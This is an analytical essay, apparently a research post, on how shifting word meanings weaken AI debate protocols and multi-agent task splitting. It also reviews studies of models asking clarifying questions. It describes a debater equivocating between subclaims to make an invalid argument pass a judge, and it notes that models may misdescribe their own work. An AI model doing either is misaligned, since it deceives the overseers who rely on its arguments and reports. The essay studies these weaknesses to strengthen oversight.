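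One reader suggested asking the debater and the absent partner yes-or-no questions instead, with the challenger winning if their answers disagreed. But a challenger could ask something so obscure that two honest people might well answer differently. Another reader worried that the partners could agree to always answer "yes", and suggested reversing the question for one of them at random. The first reader replied that the challenger could word a question so that "yes" helped the challenger's own side.

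Yes-or-no answers also reveal less than definitions do. When partners give definitions, someone has to decide whether a difference such as "dog" versus "canine" matters, but the definitions can reveal a disagreement that nobody would have thought to ask about.

### Later debate protocols

In a December 2020 update, the team listed cross-examination as its solution to ambiguity and turned to what it called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a mistake that neither debater can find. Cross-examination is unlikely to help much with these, because a debater can answer questions about an argument consistently without knowing where it goes wrong.

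*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduced a protocol to deal with such arguments. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability, and the prover uses these probabilities to choose which subclaim to debate further.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an argument that a company could safely use an AI agent to do research. The argument relies on prover-estimator debate to keep the agent honest. They acknowledge that a debater might equivocate, defining the same term differently in different subclaims and so making an invalid argument look valid. They say cross-examination avoids this but prover-estimator debate doesn't, and they list combining the two as an open problem.

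More judging wouldn't necessarily expose the change of definition. Buhl and colleagues measure debate against an ideal process that explores every branch of the argument and has a judge rule at the end of each one. Even this process might miss the change, because the judges see only the final subclaims and never compare the meanings used in different branches.

A newer protocol has the same gap. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a debater, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and her opponent, Bob, either challenges one or objects that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. For example, Alice might argue that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers support it. If she says two-thirds of the papers support it when fewer than half do, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a false subclaim by checking a random paper among those she counted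 as support.

That calculation assumes "support" has one meaning. Suppose the conclusion needs papers that tested the assumption and found it sound, but a judge who sees a single paper also accepts one that merely uses it. Alice's subclaims could then all pass, and Bob's chance of catching her would fall from one in four to zero. Bob couldn't object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors either, because two-thirds is well over half.

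In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), "cross-examination" means disputing the probabilities that the other debater gives for successive steps of a computation. This can expose a wrong probability, but the cross-examiner doesn't ask what a word meant.

### When nobody is trying to mislead

Cross-examination catches a debater whose argument depends on using a word in two senses. An honest worker whose reading has drifted uses the word in only one sense, so ten copies of that worker may all give the same definition. Questioning the worker repeatedly won't reveal an inconsistency, just as asking Wu and Xiao's models the same question again often produced the same wrong answer. Somebody has to ask both the worker and the parent the same question, because the inconsistency is between their readings.

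In the council example, that question could be whether a sixteen-year-old counts as a child. The parent would say yes and the worker no, so the error would be obvious. If the question were whether "children" means young people, both would say yes and the drift would stay hidden.

The best time to ask also differs, because a dishonest debater should answer before knowing what the opponent will challenge, while an honest worker should describe what it counted after counting it. The council's worker took its meaning of "children" from the population table, so a copy saved before it opened the table might say that children are people under eighteen, which would match the parent's definition but not the worker's count.

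Requiring this description with every answer adds one line and needs no saved copies. But it works only if the worker mentions the detail that matters and somebody compares it with the definition.

A language model may misdescribe its own work, so the parent should check the worker's description against the table where possible. The more serious weakness is that the parent and worker may both overlook the same difference. For example, if neither considers boarding-school pupils, they won't come up in the questions or the answers.

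### Do models ask when a question is unclear?

A worker could prevent some drift by asking the parent what a word means before answering. Survey respondents seldom did this. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that language models seldom did it either. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

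When Su and Cardie asked the models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When asked the questions themselves, the models usually answered more than 95 per cent of them. Even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions.

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity without showing it. That may overstate the models' ability, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would score 100 per cent on the ambiguous ones. The models tested were old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 5 per cent figure may not apply to current ones.

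They also found that models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant passages from Wikipedia. The passages made a question look answerable without settling what the person meant, much as the population table did for the council's worker. When models explained why a question was ambiguous, they mentioned people or things with the same name more often than humans did, and unclear scope much less often. The council's question is unclear in scope, so its ambiguity may be the kind that models tend to overlook.

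Telling a model to ask isn't enough, according to Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. In their experiments, models with such instructions either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Li and colleagues instead trained a model with two rewards. One depended on whether it asked when the query was ambiguous. The other measured how much more likely the correct answer became once the model had the user's reply:

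log P(correct answer | query, reply) − log P(correct answer | query)

A separate model, which doesn't change during training, calculates these probabilities. If the council's worker asks whether to include sixteen-year-olds, the reply makes 1,300 much more likely and the question earns a high reward. If the worker instead asks the council to say more about the programme, the reply may not change the probabilities.

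Training seems to make models ask more. An agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. It also correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95 per cent of all instructions, including clear ones. The second figure is important because an agent could score 100 per cent on the first by always asking.

Agents that ask questions may still ask for too much or too little. In *LHAW* (2026), agents worked on long tasks with missing details and could question a simulated user. A language model graded their questions. By its grades, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38 per cent of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31 per cent. Across all models, agents asked for too little in 26 per cent of those trials, and in 48 per cent of the ones where they failed the task. Poor questions may have caused some of those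 failures, but hard tasks could also cause both poor questions and failure.

Whether workers ask for clarification may depend more on the software around the model than on the model itself. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested five models with each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. How often agents requested clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. A parent who wants workers to ask should check that the system lets them, and perhaps try a different harness before paying for a better model.

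Answers to clarifying questions can be very useful. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), agents fixing software from incomplete instructions performed up to 74 per cent better when they could interact with the user. But they struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones, so an agent may not know when to ask.

That difficulty is likely to be greater with drift, because a subquestion whose term has drifted may not look incomplete. *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding agents, comes closer than most to testing this, because it includes some tasks with ambiguous terms and others with missing goals or constraints. But it creates the ambiguous terms by replacing clear wording with vague wording, which is itself a warning. A subquestion like "How many children live in the district?" contains no such warning, even if one of its terms has drifted.

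Ordinary questions leave things out so often that a worker can't ask about every gap. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to classify questions from several widely used tests, and found between 16 and just over 50 per cent underspecified. Models did better after the researchers rewrote these questions in full. But the researchers fitted the new wording to the known answers, so they treat the improvement as an upper limit. A parent can't fit its wording to the answer in this way. The percentages also aren't drift rates, since a worker may correctly guess what an underspecified question means.

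### Who answers for the parent?

A clarifying question is useful only if somebody can answer it reliably. Some of the OpenAI team's physics problems turned out to be so ambiguous that even the debaters were unsure which answer was correct, so the team added a person called the question-definer to tell them what a problem meant. The question-definer knew about as much physics as the judge and could read similar problems to learn what they usually assumed, but saw neither the debate nor the answer.

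For questions that debaters wrote themselves, the team also proposed that each question mean whatever a copy of its author, saved at the time of writing, would say it meant. A parent that is a language model could use the same method. Its saved copy could report what the parent had meant by "child" but would have no access to the workers' answers, so it couldn't adjust the definition to fit them.

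Questioning a saved copy of the author works less well when the author never settled on a meaning. One reader of the team's account gave the example of asking whether viruses are alive. That dispute is over what "alive" should mean, and more facts about viruses may not settle it. A saved copy could only make up a definition, and several copies might make up different ones.

The council would have the same difficulty if a worker asked about children in shared custody. Somebody would have to choose a rule, and should do so before seeing the counts, because otherwise the council could pick whichever rule puts the programme's share of children above half.
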